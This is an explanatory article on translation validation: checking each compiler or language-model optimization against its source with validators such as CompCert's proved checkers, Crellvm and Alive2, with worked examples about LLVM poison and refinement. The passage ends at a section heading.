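# Translation validation for AI-generated compilations and optimizations

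## What does it mean to check one compilation instead of proving the compiler?

A compiler translates a program from one language into another, usually from a language people write, such as C or Rust, into machine instructions. Most compilers also optimize the program by replacing parts of it with more efficient code that should do the same job. Translation validation is a method for catching the cases where the replacement does not. After each run, a separate program called the validator compares the code that went in (the source) with the code that came out (the target) and tries to prove that this target is correct for this source. The comparison need not depend on whether the target came from a conventional compiler, a search procedure, or a language model. Language models make the method newly useful because they propose wrong optimizations as well as good ones.

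### Testing, proof, and a check of each run

Compiler developers mostly rely on tests. They compile a program, run it on inputs whose answers they know, and compare the results. This finds many bugs. Leroy (2011), in *Verifying a compiler*, quotes a random-testing study by Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr, who reported more than 325 new bugs to compiler developers and found that every compiler they tried could crash on valid programs and also silently produce wrong code. But tests usually cover only a small sample of the possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible pairs of arguments, and a miscompilation may affect just one of them.

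Proving a compiler correct means stating mathematically what "correct" means, then proving that the compiler meets this statement for all source programs, using software that checks each step of the argument. The standard example is CompCert, a C compiler, which took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in the proof language Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). That effort partly explains why CompCert has had few successors. In *Alive2*, Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) judged a full proof impractical for LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang, Swift and Rust, at about 2.6 million lines of C++. Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman also objected that every change to the compiler, even a minor revision, means redoing the proof, which tends to freeze the design. They made this objection in *Translation Validation*, the 1998 paper that introduced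 the alternative of checking each compilation.

Compiler proofs have since become much faster to produce, because coding agents now write them too. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code prove one pass of the CertiCoq compiler correct. The proof took about 96 hours and 7,800 lines of Rocq, while human experts had spent several months on a closely related pass. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a port of a verified C compiler to the proof language Lean in six weeks. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports that agents working under one researcher wrote a small JavaScript engine and its proofs in four weeks.

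So the argument that proving a compiler takes too much work is weaker than it was in 1998, at least for a small, new compiler. It is as strong as ever when the generator is a language model, because the model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers and nobody knows how to prove that it will emit correct code for every input. Proof and validation also work well together. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler in Lean* (2026) describes a compiler that Claude Code wrote in full, including the proofs. The compiler relies on machine-checked proofs for some of its work and on translation validation for the rest.

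Validation checks the output of each compilation rather than the compiler itself. According to course notes from the University of Washington, a proof takes a one-time effort and covers a whole class of inputs, while validation takes some work at every compilation and covers one input and one output.

### The first validators

Pnueli, Siegel and Singerman worked on a compiler from SIGNAL, a language for control systems that run forever, to C. Their example program, MUX, repeatedly reads a number and counts down from it to 1. In SIGNAL, all the values of one step appear at once. The C version computes them one assignment after another inside an endless loop, so most of its intermediate states match nothing in the source. Pnueli and his colleagues therefore compared the two programs at a single point near the end of the loop body, where the C variables hold the same values as the SIGNAL variables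 in that step.

The validator must then prove that the C program starts in a state that corresponds to a legal starting state of the SIGNAL program, and that each step of the C program corresponds to a legal step of the SIGNAL program or to a step in which nothing visible happens. By induction, every run of the C program, however long, then matches some run of the SIGNAL program. If the proof fails, the validator is meant to produce a counterexample, a scenario in which the two programs behave differently.

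All this ran automatically only because the code generator was regular. Each loop body it produced computed its flags, read inputs, calculated outputs, wrote them and updated the stored values, always in that order. Pnueli and colleagues used this fixed structure to construct the correspondence, and they expected each compiler to need its own validator. A validator for code from a language model can't rely on such a structure.

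*Translation Validation for an Optimizing Compiler* (Necula, 2000) applies the idea to GCC, a production compiler that was not designed to support it. The validator compares GCC's intermediate code before and after each pass and infers what the pass did by building a simulation relation, which is a list of matching points in the two programs and the equalities that must hold at each pair of points.

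One of his examples shows how this works. A loop stores the value g·i + 3 at position i of an array. The optimized loop avoids the multiplication: it keeps a running value r, which starts at 3, and adds g on each pass. At the top of the loop the relation contains the equality g·i + 3 = r. To check it, the validator assumes the equality at the start of an iteration and derives it again for the end, where i has become i + 1 and r has become r + g:

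g·(i + 1) + 3 = (g·i + 3) + g = r + g.

The derivation also requires that storing into the array does not change g. GCC relies on this assumption, and so did Necula's validator. The assumption can fail because in C an index can run past the end of an array. A validator that relies on the same assumption as the compiler cannot detect that the assumption is wrong.

Necula ran the validator while compiling GCC 2.91 (5,909 functions) and the Linux 2.2 kernel (2,627 functions). On GCC, it failed to resolve 0.01% of the correctness conditions for instruction scheduling, 0.1% for register allocation, and 3.5% for common subexpression elimination, which removes repeated computations. For some optimizations, it raised a false alarm on about one function in ten. Checking a pass took roughly four times as long as the pass itself. The validator also flagged two known bugs in an older GCC, but along with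 one of them it raised three false alarms in a 100-line program, and Necula wrote that nobody would use the tool in practice until that improved. The validator was 10,500 lines of code, about the size of a single GCC pass.

### LLVM IR and the tools around it

Most of the recent work concerns LLVM. Its front ends translate C, C++, Swift, Rust and other languages into a common intermediate language, LLVM IR. Optimization passes rewrite the IR, and back ends turn the result into assembly. The IR resembles assembly with types, where `i8` is an 8-bit integer and `i32` a 32-bit one. Each register gets its value at exactly one place in the code.

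Many of the rewrites are peephole optimizations, which replace a short instruction sequence with a more efficient one, such as a left shift by 3 in place of a multiplication by 8. Compiler developers write these as fixed rules, whereas a superoptimizer searches for the best instruction sequence for a given computation. The search produces many candidates that match the original on a few test inputs but fail on others, so it needs a stricter check.

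An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can often supply a proof. Given a logical formula over numbers, bit-vectors or arrays, it either finds values that make the formula true or establishes that there are none. To check an optimization, the validator builds a formula that can be made true exactly when some input makes the target misbehave. Any values the solver finds are a counterexample, and a result that none exist is the proof.

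### Refinement

"Misbehave" needs a definition that allows some differences between what the source and target do. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* gives two reasons. The C standard often leaves the order of evaluation open, so a compiler picks one order and the target has fewer possible behaviours than the source. And if a program divides by zero but never uses the result, an optimizer may delete the division, which is acceptable even though the source could crash and the target cannot.

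The right relation is refinement, which means that the target shows only behaviours the source allows. In LLVM, this depends on how the IR treats operations with no sensible result, which fall into several grades. Immediate undefined behaviour, such as division by zero, allows the program to do anything. According to LLVM's undefined-behaviour manual, an optimizer may even delete a `printf` that comes before the offending operation.

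Poison is milder. It marks the result of, say, a forbidden overflow and spreads to anything computed from it, but does no harm until the program uses it where it needs a real value, such as to decide a branch. This lets an optimizer move an addition to a point where the program may not need the result. Moving a division the same way can introduce a bug. The manual's example is a function that divides by `v` only if a flag is set. If the rewritten version computes the division first and checks the flag afterwards, it divides by zero when the flag is off and `v` is zero, whereas the original returns 0.

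Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean*, define refinement case by case. For every input:

- if the source triggers immediate undefined behaviour, the target may do anything;
- if the source returns poison, the target may return poison or any other value, but must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour;
- if the source returns a defined value, the target must return the same value and must not trigger immediate undefined behaviour.

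If neither undefined behaviour nor poison can arise, the check is for plain equality. Otherwise, it matters which function is the original and which is the replacement. In *Alive2 Part 1*, Lopes and Regehr compare a function that returns x/y with one that returns 8888 when y is zero and x/y otherwise. The second refines the first because the first is undefined when y is zero. If the two are swapped, the check fails because the rewrite would make a defined result undefined.

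The three cases leave out undef, an older LLVM value that may take a different arbitrary value at each use. If y is undef, replacing 2·y with y + y is wrong, because 2·y is always even, but the two uses of y in y + y may take the values 1 and 0, which add up to 1. LLVM has deprecated undef, but uninitialized memory still contains it. Lobo, McIver and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Removing Undef Values from LLVM IR*, counted 136 miscompilations that the validator Alive2 finds when run on LLVM's own test suite, 25 of which are wrong only because undef exists.

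### An example on 8-bit integers

Take the rewrite of (x·2)/2 to x. In LLVM IR the source is:

```
%m = mul nsw i8 %x, 2
%r = sdiv i8 %m, 2
```

The flag `nsw`, "no signed wrap", makes the multiplication return poison if the result does not fit. A signed 8-bit integer runs from −128 to 127, so 2x fits when x is between −64 and 63. For those 128 values, the division recovers x, and the third case of the definition holds. For the other 128, the product is poison and so is the quotient, and the second case allows the target to return any value, including x. The rewrite is therefore correct for all 256 values.

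Without the flag, the multiplication wraps around modulo 256, and every input has a defined result. For x = 100, the product is 200, which wraps to 200 − 256 = −56, and half of that is −28. The target returns 100 instead. One such input is enough to refute the rewrite, and here all 128 values outside the range from −64 to 63 do so.

| x | source with `nsw` | source without `nsw` | target |
|---|---|---|---|
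| 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | poison | −28 | 100 |
| −100 | poison | 28 | −100 |

A validator that required equivalence would reject the rewrite in both versions, since poison and 100 are different results. Both versions would pass a test suite that used only small numbers.

Real compilers make this distinction. In C, signed integer overflow is undefined, while unsigned integers wrap. The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) lists simplifying (x*2)/2 to x among the optimizations that undefined signed overflow allows. *Why signed (x*2)/2 folds to x but unsigned doesn't*, by lichtung, shows Clang 21 applying this simplification to signed 32-bit integers. For unsigned integers, Clang keeps the effect of the wraparound, which is to clear the top bit of x.

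### Keeping the original when the check fails

A validator is sound if it never accepts a wrong target, and complete if it accepts every correct one. No validator for general programs can be both, because whether two programs match is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle the question in all cases. Leroy concludes that a validator should reject a target whenever it cannot establish that the target is correct. Many validators have a third verdict, inconclusive, for when the solver runs out of time or the code uses a feature the validator does not support. For safety, this verdict has to count as a rejection.

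An unsound validator is worse than an incomplete one because it can let broken code into the program, whereas an incomplete validator only rejects good optimizations, as Necula's did with its false alarms. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a validator that rejects everything is sound.

Leroy shows how to build a trustworthy compiler from an untrustworthy one. The new compiler runs the untrustworthy one and passes its output to a validator. It returns the code if the validator accepts it and reports an error otherwise. If the validator is proved sound, this combination offers guarantees as strong as those of a proved compiler. The argument makes no assumption about how the code was produced.

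When the validator rejects an optimizer's target, the optimizer can keep the original code instead of reporting an error, because source and target are in the same language and any code refines itself. Suppose a language model rewrites 1,000 functions and gets 900 of them wrong. A sound validator rejects all 900, and perhaps 20 of the correct ones because it is incomplete. The program ends up with 80 new functions and 920 old ones, and it is still correct. The model's mistakes waste computing time and leave some functions slower than they could have been. Refinement is also transitive, so an accepted target can serve as the source for another attempt.

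Refinement doesn't cover speed, so someone still has to measure whether the 80 new functions are any faster. It also takes the source as the standard, so a bug in the original counts as behaviour to preserve. The guarantee depends on the validator being sound. This matters more with a language model than with an ordinary compiler, because a model can submit thousands of candidates, and each is another chance to hit a gap in the check. Pnueli and colleagues recognised early on that a validator is itself a program and may have bugs, so they split theirs in two. A complicated analyser searches for a proof and writes it down, and a much smaller checker, which they considered simple enough to verify almost by inspection, decides whether to accept it.

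## How can the validator itself be proved correct?

Pnueli and colleagues hoped to keep their checker small enough to verify almost by inspection. CompCert's developers instead wrote machine-checked proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq) that their validators are correct. A validator with such a proof cannot accept wrong code unless something the proof relies on is wrong, such as the definition of what an instruction does.

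### Two kinds of compiler pass

CompCert turns C into assembly through a chain of passes. In 2009 Leroy counted 14 of them, with eight intermediate languages. If each pass preserves the behaviour of its input, so does the whole chain, which lets the developers choose how to verify each pass separately. Fasse (2021) describes the options. A developer can write the pass in Rocq's own programming language and prove it correct directly, as Leroy did for constant propagation and most of the others. Alternatively, the developer can write an unproved program, usually in OCaml, which CompCert's developers call an oracle. A validator written and proved in Rocq then checks every output of the oracle.

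Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, states what the proof of a validator must show:

for all S and T, if validate(S, T) = true, then T preserves the behaviour of S.

"Preserves" means refinement here. The theorem does not mention the oracle, and it leaves open whether the validator ever returns true.

Both omissions save work. Much of an optimizer is code for deciding what would be profitable, and a direct proof has to deal with that code. Rocq also accepts only programs that provably terminate and have no mutable data, which rules out many standard ways of writing a fast optimizer. Tristan and Leroy, in *Formal Verification of Translation Validators*, point out that an oracle isn't bound by these restrictions. It can update its data in place, and nobody has to prove that it halts. It can even use a probabilistic algorithm that usually, but not always, produces correct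 code. One validator can also check the output of several oracles, so a single proof may save work for each of them.

### Checking a block of four instructions

Tristan and Leroy published their validators in 2008 and believed them to be the first with fully mechanized proofs. The simpler one checks list scheduling, an optimization that reorders instructions so that the processor has something to do while it waits for slow ones. List scheduling moves instructions only within a basic block, a stretch of code without branches. Take this block:

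```
1  x := load(p)
2  y := x + a
3  z := c / d
4  a := c + 1
```

A load from memory can take several cycles, and instruction 2 needs the result, so a scheduler will try to put another instruction between them. Instruction 3 can safely go there, but instruction 4 can't, because it would overwrite `a` before instruction 2 has read it.

The validator executes both versions of the block symbolically, with names in place of numbers, rather than looking for conflicts of this kind. Here p₀ is the value of `p` at the start of the block, and M₀ is the initial contents of memory. After instruction 1, `x` holds load(M₀, p₀), and after instruction 2, `y` holds load(M₀, p₀) + a₀. At the end, every variable has a term that gives its final value as a function of the initial values.

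| Variable | Original order | Order 1, 3, 2, 4 | Order 1, 4, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | load(M₀, p₀) | load(M₀, p₀) | load(M₀, p₀) |
| y | load(M₀, p₀) + a₀ | load(M₀, p₀) + a₀ | load(M₀, p₀) + (c₀ + 1) |
| z | c₀ / d₀ | c₀ / d₀ | c₀ / d₀ |
| a | c₀ + 1 | c₀ + 1 | c₀ + 1 |

The order 1, 3, 2, 4 yields the same terms as the original, so the validator accepts it. Moving instruction 4 up changes the term for `y`, so the validator rejects the block.

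Equal terms are not quite enough. Suppose a buggy scheduler inserts `z := c / p` just before instruction 3. Instruction 3 overwrites the result, so all the final terms stay the same, yet the new block crashes whenever `p` is zero. The validator therefore also collects every operation that a block performs, written as a term. For the original block, this set contains load(M₀, p₀), load(M₀, p₀) + a₀, c₀ / d₀ and c₀ + 1. The buggy block adds c₀ / p₀, and the validator rejects it. (Recording only the operations that can fail would do, but Tristan and Leroy kept them all for simplicity.)

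If m₁ and s₁ are the terms and the set of operations for the original block, and m₂ and s₂ those for the new one, the whole test is

m₂ = m₁ and s₂ ⊆ s₁.

The new block may drop an operation that could have failed, but it may not introduce one.

The proof that this test is sound is short. Suppose the original block runs without error from some starting state. Then every operation in s₁ has a well-defined result in that state. Since s₂ is a subset of s₁, so does every operation in s₂, and the new block also runs without error. Its final state is the one m₂ describes, and m₂ equals m₁, so both blocks finish in the same state. For a whole function, the validator goes through the two instruction lists together, compares the blocks in pairs and requires the branches between them to be identical.

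This argument doesn't use the latencies, priorities or data dependencies that the scheduler works with. Tristan and Leroy thought a direct proof of scheduling would be much harder, though they admitted they had no experience to back this up. Yang, Shirako and Sarkar have since directly proved a list scheduler correct in *Fully Verified Instruction Scheduling* (2024). Their proof takes the heuristic as a parameter, so a developer can replace the heuristic without changing the proof. Validation is therefore not the only way to keep heuristics out of the proof for a transformation this orderly.

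The validators for list scheduling and the more ambitious trace scheduling took one person-year and about 11,000 lines of Rocq, two thirds of them proofs. Tristan and Leroy tested them on only about a dozen small programs. All the schedules passed, and checking a schedule usually took about as long as producing it. The exception was an implementation of AES encryption, which took 56 milliseconds to list-schedule and 550 to validate. The validator for trace scheduling also caught a bug that its developers had not planted. The 2008 proofs cover only executions that terminate.

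### Branches, registers and loops

Trace scheduling also moves instructions past branches. When an instruction moves from before a branch to one side of it, the scheduler inserts a copy on the other side, where the instruction must still run. The blocks of the original and scheduled programs then no longer match one to one. Tristan and Leroy convert both programs into trees, where each path from root to leaf is one route through a loop-free stretch of code. The validator executes two matching trees symbolically side by side. At each branch it checks that both programs test the same condition on equal symbolic values, and at each leaf it applies the test for blocks. The conversion to trees is intricate, so they also left it unproved and wrote another validator to check it.

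A register allocator assigns a function's variables, however many there are, to the processor's few registers and puts the rest on the stack. In *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling*, Rideau and Leroy (2010) check the result with equations between variables and their locations, working backwards from the end of the function. Suppose the source has `z := x + y` and the allocated code has `EAX := EAX + EBX`, where EAX and EBX are registers. If z = EAX must hold after the addition, then x = EAX and y = EBX must hold before it. If x = EAX must also hold after the addition, the validator rejects the code, because the addition has overwritten EAX. At the start of the function, the remaining equations must match where the calling convention puts the arguments.

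That validator has 350 lines of code and 900 lines of proof. Rideau and Leroy put a complete direct proof of CompCert's original allocation and spilling at more than 10,000 lines. Validation added 6% to compilation time. On CompCert's test suite it raised no false alarms, and it exposed several mistakes in a new spilling strategy. CompCert later adopted the method. *Module Allocation*, in its source documentation, describes register allocation by an external oracle followed by validation.

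Loops need something more, since symbolic execution cannot follow an unknown number of iterations to the end. Software pipelining starts one iteration of a loop before the previous one has finished. It turns a loop with body B into a prologue P that gets the first iterations going, a new loop body K, and an epilogue E that finishes the iterations still in progress. Tristan and Leroy (2010), in *A simple, verified validator for software pipelining*, showed that symbolic evaluation can handle this case too. In the simplest version, it is enough to compare two pairs of loop-free programs. P followed by E must do the same as some fixed number of B's, say two, and K followed by E must do the same as E followed by B. For a pipelined loop that runs K twice, this gives

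P K K E = P K E B = P E B B = B B B B,

and the same exchange works for any number of rounds. Tristan and Leroy proved their algorithm sound and reported that it seems to accept the output of most scheduling algorithms of this type.

Lazy code motion, which moves repeated computations to places where they run less often, needs facts that hold across blocks, for instance that a register already contains a·b. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Bonneau, Boulmé and colleagues, 2023) uses glue invariants, which relate the two programs at chosen points, much like Necula's equality between g·i + 3 and r. Symbolic execution checks that these invariants continue to hold. Finding such facts can be difficult, so the validator in *Lazy Code Transformations in a Formally Verified Compiler* takes hints from the oracle. A wrong hint can prevent an optimization, but it can't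 make a proved validator accept wrong code. *Verified Validation for Affine Scheduling in Polyhedral Compilation* (Li, Liang and Feng, 2024) extends proved validation to an optimization that reorders the iterations of nested loops. Its validator works with both CompCert and Pluto, an existing optimizer that was not designed for proofs.

### Making the check fast enough

The slow AES result pointed to a serious problem in the 2008 validators. Suppose every instruction in a block adds the previous result to itself, so that r₁ := r₀ + r₀, r₂ := r₁ + r₁, and so on. Written out in full, the term for r₁ contains r₀ twice, the term for r₂ four times, and the term for r₃₀ more than a billion times. A computer can store each repeated subterm once, but the validators' comparison ignored this sharing and walked through every copy. Gourdin's *Formally verified postpass scheduling with peephole optimization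 for AArch64* reports that the proved scheduler never reached a release.

Six, Boulmé and Monniaux solved this with hash-consing, which keeps a table of every term built so far. When the validator needs a term with the same operator and subterms as an earlier one, it reuses the stored copy. Equal terms then share a memory address, so the validator can compare them in one step, however large they are. The table is unproved OCaml code, and the validator checks its results at run time. The Rocq proof's only assumption about addresses is that terms at the same address are equal, so if the table fails to share equal terms, the worst outcome is that the validator rejects a correct compilation.

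Gourdin adapted this validator to AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, in about three person-months. His oracle schedules the finished assembly and merges pairs of loads or stores into single instructions. The validator splits the merged instructions back into pairs before it executes the blocks symbolically, which keeps the comparison simple. On a Raspberry Pi 3, the oracle alone improved performance by 9.11% on average, and by 22% when combined with an earlier scheduling pass. It added 5.46% when all of the group's other optimizations were already on.

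The earlier pass works on superblocks, which have one entry, possibly several exits, and no loops. Verimag's *The CompCert verified compiler* (2021) lists it among the validated passes, along with a general checker for code duplication that serves several oracles. At each exit of a superblock, the validator compares memory and only those registers that later code may read. Bonneau and colleagues illustrate the direction of the check with a division whose result is not needed if the program leaves at the first exit. The scheduler may move the division from before that exit to after it, but not the other way, because the new code could then crash where the old code would have left safely.

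They also measured whole programs on four processors. Their baseline omits loop unrolling and one optimization that removes repeated computations. The figures are average changes in cycle count, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Processor | Against the baseline | Against GCC at -O2 |
|---|---|---|
| Arm Cortex-A53 | −16% | +10% |
| Rocket (RISC-V) | −10% | +29% |
| Intel Xeon | −21% | +21% |
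| Kalray KV3 | −11% | +8% |

Scheduling accounts for only part of these gains. The largest is on the Xeon, for which the group lists no scheduler. Gourdin's figures are better evidence of what scheduling contributes. On average, GCC still produced faster code on all four processors, though by less than 10% on the Kalray chip.

### Asking the optimizer for a proof

CompCert's validators mostly infer why a target is correct. *Crellvm* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2018) instead changes LLVM so that its optimizer outputs a proof of each transformation. A checker, itself proved correct in Rocq, then checks the proof.

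Suppose the source computes `x := a + 1` and later `y := x + 2`, and LLVM replaces the second instruction with `y := a + 3`. The proof contains the assertion x = a + 1 for every line between the two instructions. For the second instruction, it also includes the name of the rule by which (a + 1) + 2 equals a + 3. The checker confirms that the assertion holds after each line, then applies the rule to show that `y` has the same value in both programs.

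Kang and colleagues covered large parts of two major passes. One moves variables from memory into registers, and the other removes computations whose results the program already has. The code that writes the proofs is 213 and 440 lines long for the two passes, about 40% of the length of the compiler code it describes. Peephole optimizations needed 1.9 lines of proof-writing code for each line of the optimizer, so they recommended using an SMT solver for those instead.

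The Crellvm project ran about 2.2 million checks on programs totaling 5.3 million lines of C. The checker accepted 74% of the transformations. Another 26% used features that Crellvm did not support, mostly vector operations. Only 463 failed, all because of real bugs in LLVM. The project found four previously unknown miscompilation bugs that had been in LLVM for seven or eight years.

One of these bugs shows why tests had missed them. A loop reads a variable that has no value yet, passes it to a function `foo`, and then stores 42 in it. From the second iteration on, `foo` should receive 42, but in the code LLVM produced it received undef every time. In the benchmark where this happened, the function never really used its argument, so the program still gave the right answer. Crellvm caught the error because it checks the reasoning behind the transformation as well as the result.

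Proof checking was slow. For the pass that moves variables into registers, the optimization took 8.6 seconds across all the programs, while checking the proofs took 21,260 seconds. Kang and colleagues suggested using ordinary LLVM for daily work and running the checked version now and then.

The guarantee also has gaps. Kang and colleagues proved only 9 of the 221 inference rules they installed, and left the arithmetic rules unproved. They found one of the four bugs while trying to prove a rule copied from LLVM's own logic, which turned out to be false. Their proofs used a model of LLVM IR that did not handle undef and poison properly. They also relied on an unproved LLVM tool, which turned out to have a bug, to confirm that the proof-writing compiler had produced the same code as the ordinary one.

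The method also requires more from the generator than CompCert does. Somebody who understands an LLVM pass can add code that records why its changes are correct. A generator that outputs only the finished program, as a search procedure might, doesn't provide the record that the checker needs.

### What CompCert still trusts

A proof about a compiler covers only what is modelled. In 2009, according to Leroy, CompCert's proof began after parsing and type-checking and ended before the compiler printed its assembly code. The system's assembler and linker then turned that code into an executable, outside the proof. The trusted base also includes Rocq itself, the tool that extracts OCaml code from the Rocq development, and the OCaml compiler that turns this code into a running program.

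The formal descriptions of C and of the assembly language must also be trusted, and Gourdin found errors in them. CompCert's assembly language has some instructions that an unproved part of the compiler later expands into several real ones. The formal descriptions of three of these instructions misstated their effect on a scratch register. This did no harm for years, because CompCert never reordered instructions at that level. Once a scheduler did, it could place two such instructions so that one destroyed a value the other needed. The validator could not detect the error because it relied on the same faulty description. CompCert's maintainers have since corrected the description.

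Random testing gives an independent check on these proofs. Yang, Chen, Eide and Regehr tested CompCert on programs randomly generated by a tool called Csmith. The wrong-code bugs they reported were outside the proved part. Six were in the front end, which was then unproved, and one of these made CompCert treat a signed comparison as unsigned. Two more occurred because the formal description of PowerPC assembly language left out an instruction's 16-bit limit, which the size of large stack frames exceeded. Leroy then extended the proved part of the front end. By early 2011 the testers had spent about six CPU-years on CompCert, and its development version was the only compiler in which they could not find wrong-code errors. They had found bugs in the optimization passes of all the other compilers, but none in CompCert's.

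### When the validator rejects correct code

The theorem does not guarantee that the validator accepts every correct compilation, so a user's correct program may still fail to compile. Tristan and Leroy's validators compare terms symbol by symbol, so they reject y + x in place of x + y. They also treat memory as a single object, so they reject a block that swaps two stores even when the addresses are different. Tristan and Leroy believed but did not prove that their validators raise no false alarms for the kind of reordering they had in mind.

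In CompCert's basic design, a rejection stops the compilation with an error. If the validator rejects a schedule, the compiler could instead keep the original instruction order. This wouldn't work for register allocation, because the code before allocation uses an unlimited number of variables and no processor can run it. The compiler would need a second, simpler allocator as a fallback.

*Register Allocation*, a blog post from Gallium, the French research group where CompCert was developed, describes working with such a validator. An intern replaced CompCert's allocator with one that uses an integer linear programming solver, a general tool for optimizing under constraints, for part of the problem. He kept Rideau and Leroy's validator, after updating it for changes in CompCert. The new allocator had many bugs at first, but he fixed them without having to prove anything about the allocator.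 It did much better than the old one on a program he had written to show its strengths, but results on CompCert's standard benchmarks were mixed. Compiling them took about five minutes instead of two seconds, and the solver ran out of memory on some.

A language model could replace the solver without any change to the theorem. It could also just supply the heuristic for the scheduler that Yang and colleagues proved correct, where a bad choice would only make the code slower. But these validators are too narrow for a model that rewrites code freely. Rideau and Leroy's validator requires both programs to perform the same operations on the same values, apart from moves and dead code. Tristan and Leroy's scheduling validators reject even a left shift by 2 in place of a multiplication by 4. To accept such changes, a validator would need to reason about arithmetic on machine integers.

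## How does Alive2 decide whether a rewrite is correct?

SMT solvers can reason about machine integers, and LLVM developers have used one to check peephole optimizations since 2015. Their current tool, Alive2, takes two versions of an LLVM function and uses the solver Z3 to search for an input on which the second version fails to refine the first. CompCert's developers proved their validators correct. Nobody has done the same for Alive2, but it accepts a much wider range of rewrites.

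### Alive and its rules

Alive2's predecessor, Alive, checked optimization rules instead of compiled code. Lopes, Menendez and colleagues (2015), in *Provably Correct Peephole Optimizations with Alive*, concentrated on InstCombine because random testing had shown it to be the buggiest file in LLVM. With Alive, a developer writes a rule in a small language that resembles LLVM IR:

```
%n = xor %x, -1
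%r = add %n, C
=>
%r = sub C-1, %x
```

The `xor` flips every bit of x, which gives −x − 1, so adding the constant C gives (C − 1) − x. The rule doesn't specify the value of C or the width of the integers. For each possible width up to 64 bits, Alive uses Z3 to check that the target refines the source for all values of x and C.

Lopes, Menendez and colleagues translated more than 300 of LLVM's rules into this language and found eight of them wrong. One replaced (X << C1) / C2 with X / (C2 / (1 << C1)) whenever 1 << C1 divides C2. Alive's counterexample uses 4-bit integers, with X = −1, C1 = 3 and C2 = −8. In the source, the shift gives −8, and −8 / −8 is 1. In the target, 1 << 3 should be 8, but a signed 4-bit integer can't exceed 7, so the result wraps to −8. The divisor is then −8 / −8 = 1, and the target returns −1. The developers made Z3 favour counterexamples with widths such as 4 and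 8 bits, because wider ones are hard to read and with one or two bits almost every value is a corner case.

Alive did not support loops, floating-point numbers or vectors, and only an experimental version supported branches. It also checked rules written in its own language, while LLVM ran handwritten C++. Alive2 reads LLVM IR directly, so it can check an optimizer's actual output, whether that is one peephole rewrite or a whole function after several passes. Its proofs are less general because real IR has fixed widths, so a proof about two 8-bit functions covers only 8-bit integers. Ecosyste.ms' *Alive*, an index entry that reproduces the old tool's README, lists Alive as in maintenance mode and directs users to Alive2.

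### From LLVM code to formulas

Alive2 can run as a plugin inside LLVM. It translates a function into its own intermediate representation, lets the unmodified LLVM pass run, then translates the optimized function and compares the two. A standalone tool and a website accept any two functions, so the second function could come from a language model. Alive2 uses LLVM's parser to read the code but avoids LLVM's analyses, since these might contain the bug. According to Lopes and colleagues, its trusted base is that parser, Z3, and about 23,000 lines of C++ in Alive2 itself.

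Take a function that adds three 8-bit integers, and a target that adds them in a different order:

```
define i8 @src(i8 %a, i8 %b, i8 %c) {
  %s = add nsw i8 %a, %b
  %r = add nsw i8 %s, %c
  ret i8 %r
}

define i8 @tgt(i8 %a, i8 %b, i8 %c) {
  %t = add i8 %b, %c
  %r = add i8 %a, %t
  ret i8 %r
}
```

The additions in the source have the `nsw` flag, so each returns poison if its signed sum overflows. The target drops the flag. A buggy optimizer might have kept it on both additions, which gives a second target to check.

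Alive2 executes each function symbolically, as CompCert's scheduling validators do, but it keeps two formulas for each register: one for the value and one for the condition under which that value is poison. The condition for overflow is simple to write down. Extend both operands by one bit and add them. If the 9-bit sum differs from the 8-bit sum extended to 9 bits, the addition has overflowed. For ordinary arguments, the three versions of the function give these formulas, with all sums modulo 256:

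| | Source | Target without `nsw` | Target with `nsw` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return value | (a + b) + c | a + (b + c) | a + (b + c) |
| Poison when | a + b overflows, or adding c does | never | b + c overflows, or adding a does |
| Undefined behaviour | never | never | never |

Where two paths through a function meet, Alive2 combines their values into an if-then-else formula on the branch condition instead of following each path separately, so it still has one value per register. Branching on undef or poison is immediate undefined behaviour, so after a branch Alive2 can treat the condition as well defined, which simplifies later formulas. At the end, it has the return value with its poison condition, a formula for when the function triggers undefined behaviour, and the final contents of memory. It also has a formula for when the function never returns, for example because it calls `exit`.

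### The right target and the wrong one

Alive2 uses Z3 to search for a counterexample. For the target without flags, Z3 finds no values of a, b and c that make the target poison when the source is not, because this target is never poison. It also finds no values that make the results differ when the source is free of poison, because addition modulo 256 gives the same sum in either order. Neither function can trigger undefined behaviour or access memory, so Alive2 reports that the transformation "seems to be correct".

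The target with flags has the same return value but a different poison condition. Now Z3 can find a counterexample, such as a = −100, b = 100 and c = 100:

| Step | Source | Target with `nsw` |
|---|---|---|
| First addition | −100 + 100 = 0 | 100 + 100 overflows: poison |
| Second addition | 0 + 100 = 100 | −100 + poison = poison |
| Return value | 100 | poison |

Running the compiled code on this input would probably not reveal the mistake, because processors have no `nsw` flag. An ordinary 8-bit addition wraps 200 to −56, and −100 + (−56) = −156 wraps to 100, which is the right answer. The error does damage only if another optimization relies on the flag. For example, Lopes, Menendez and colleagues note that LLVM may simplify the test x + 1 > x to "true" if x + 1 has the `nsw` flag.

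LLVM has had this bug. One optimization used vector instructions to sum four array elements in pairs, but kept `nsw` on the new additions. Alive2 caught the error, and dropping the flag fixed it. That isn't always enough. *LoopIdiomRecognize*, a 2021 report by nunoplopes, describes a loop optimization that created an overflowing `add nsw` and still gave a wrong result without the flag.

Flag errors still turned up in 2026. LLVM's *[LICM] Drop poison-generating flags when reassociating an icmp* fixes a pass that would turn x + 5 < 100 into x < 95 but keep the `samesign` flag, which makes a comparison return poison if its operands have opposite signs. For x = −3, the original compares 2 with 100 and returns true, but the rewritten version compares −3 with 95 and returns poison. The bug came to light during a large run in which the language model Claude Opus 4.7 searched LLVM for bugs.

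### Why the query needs quantifiers

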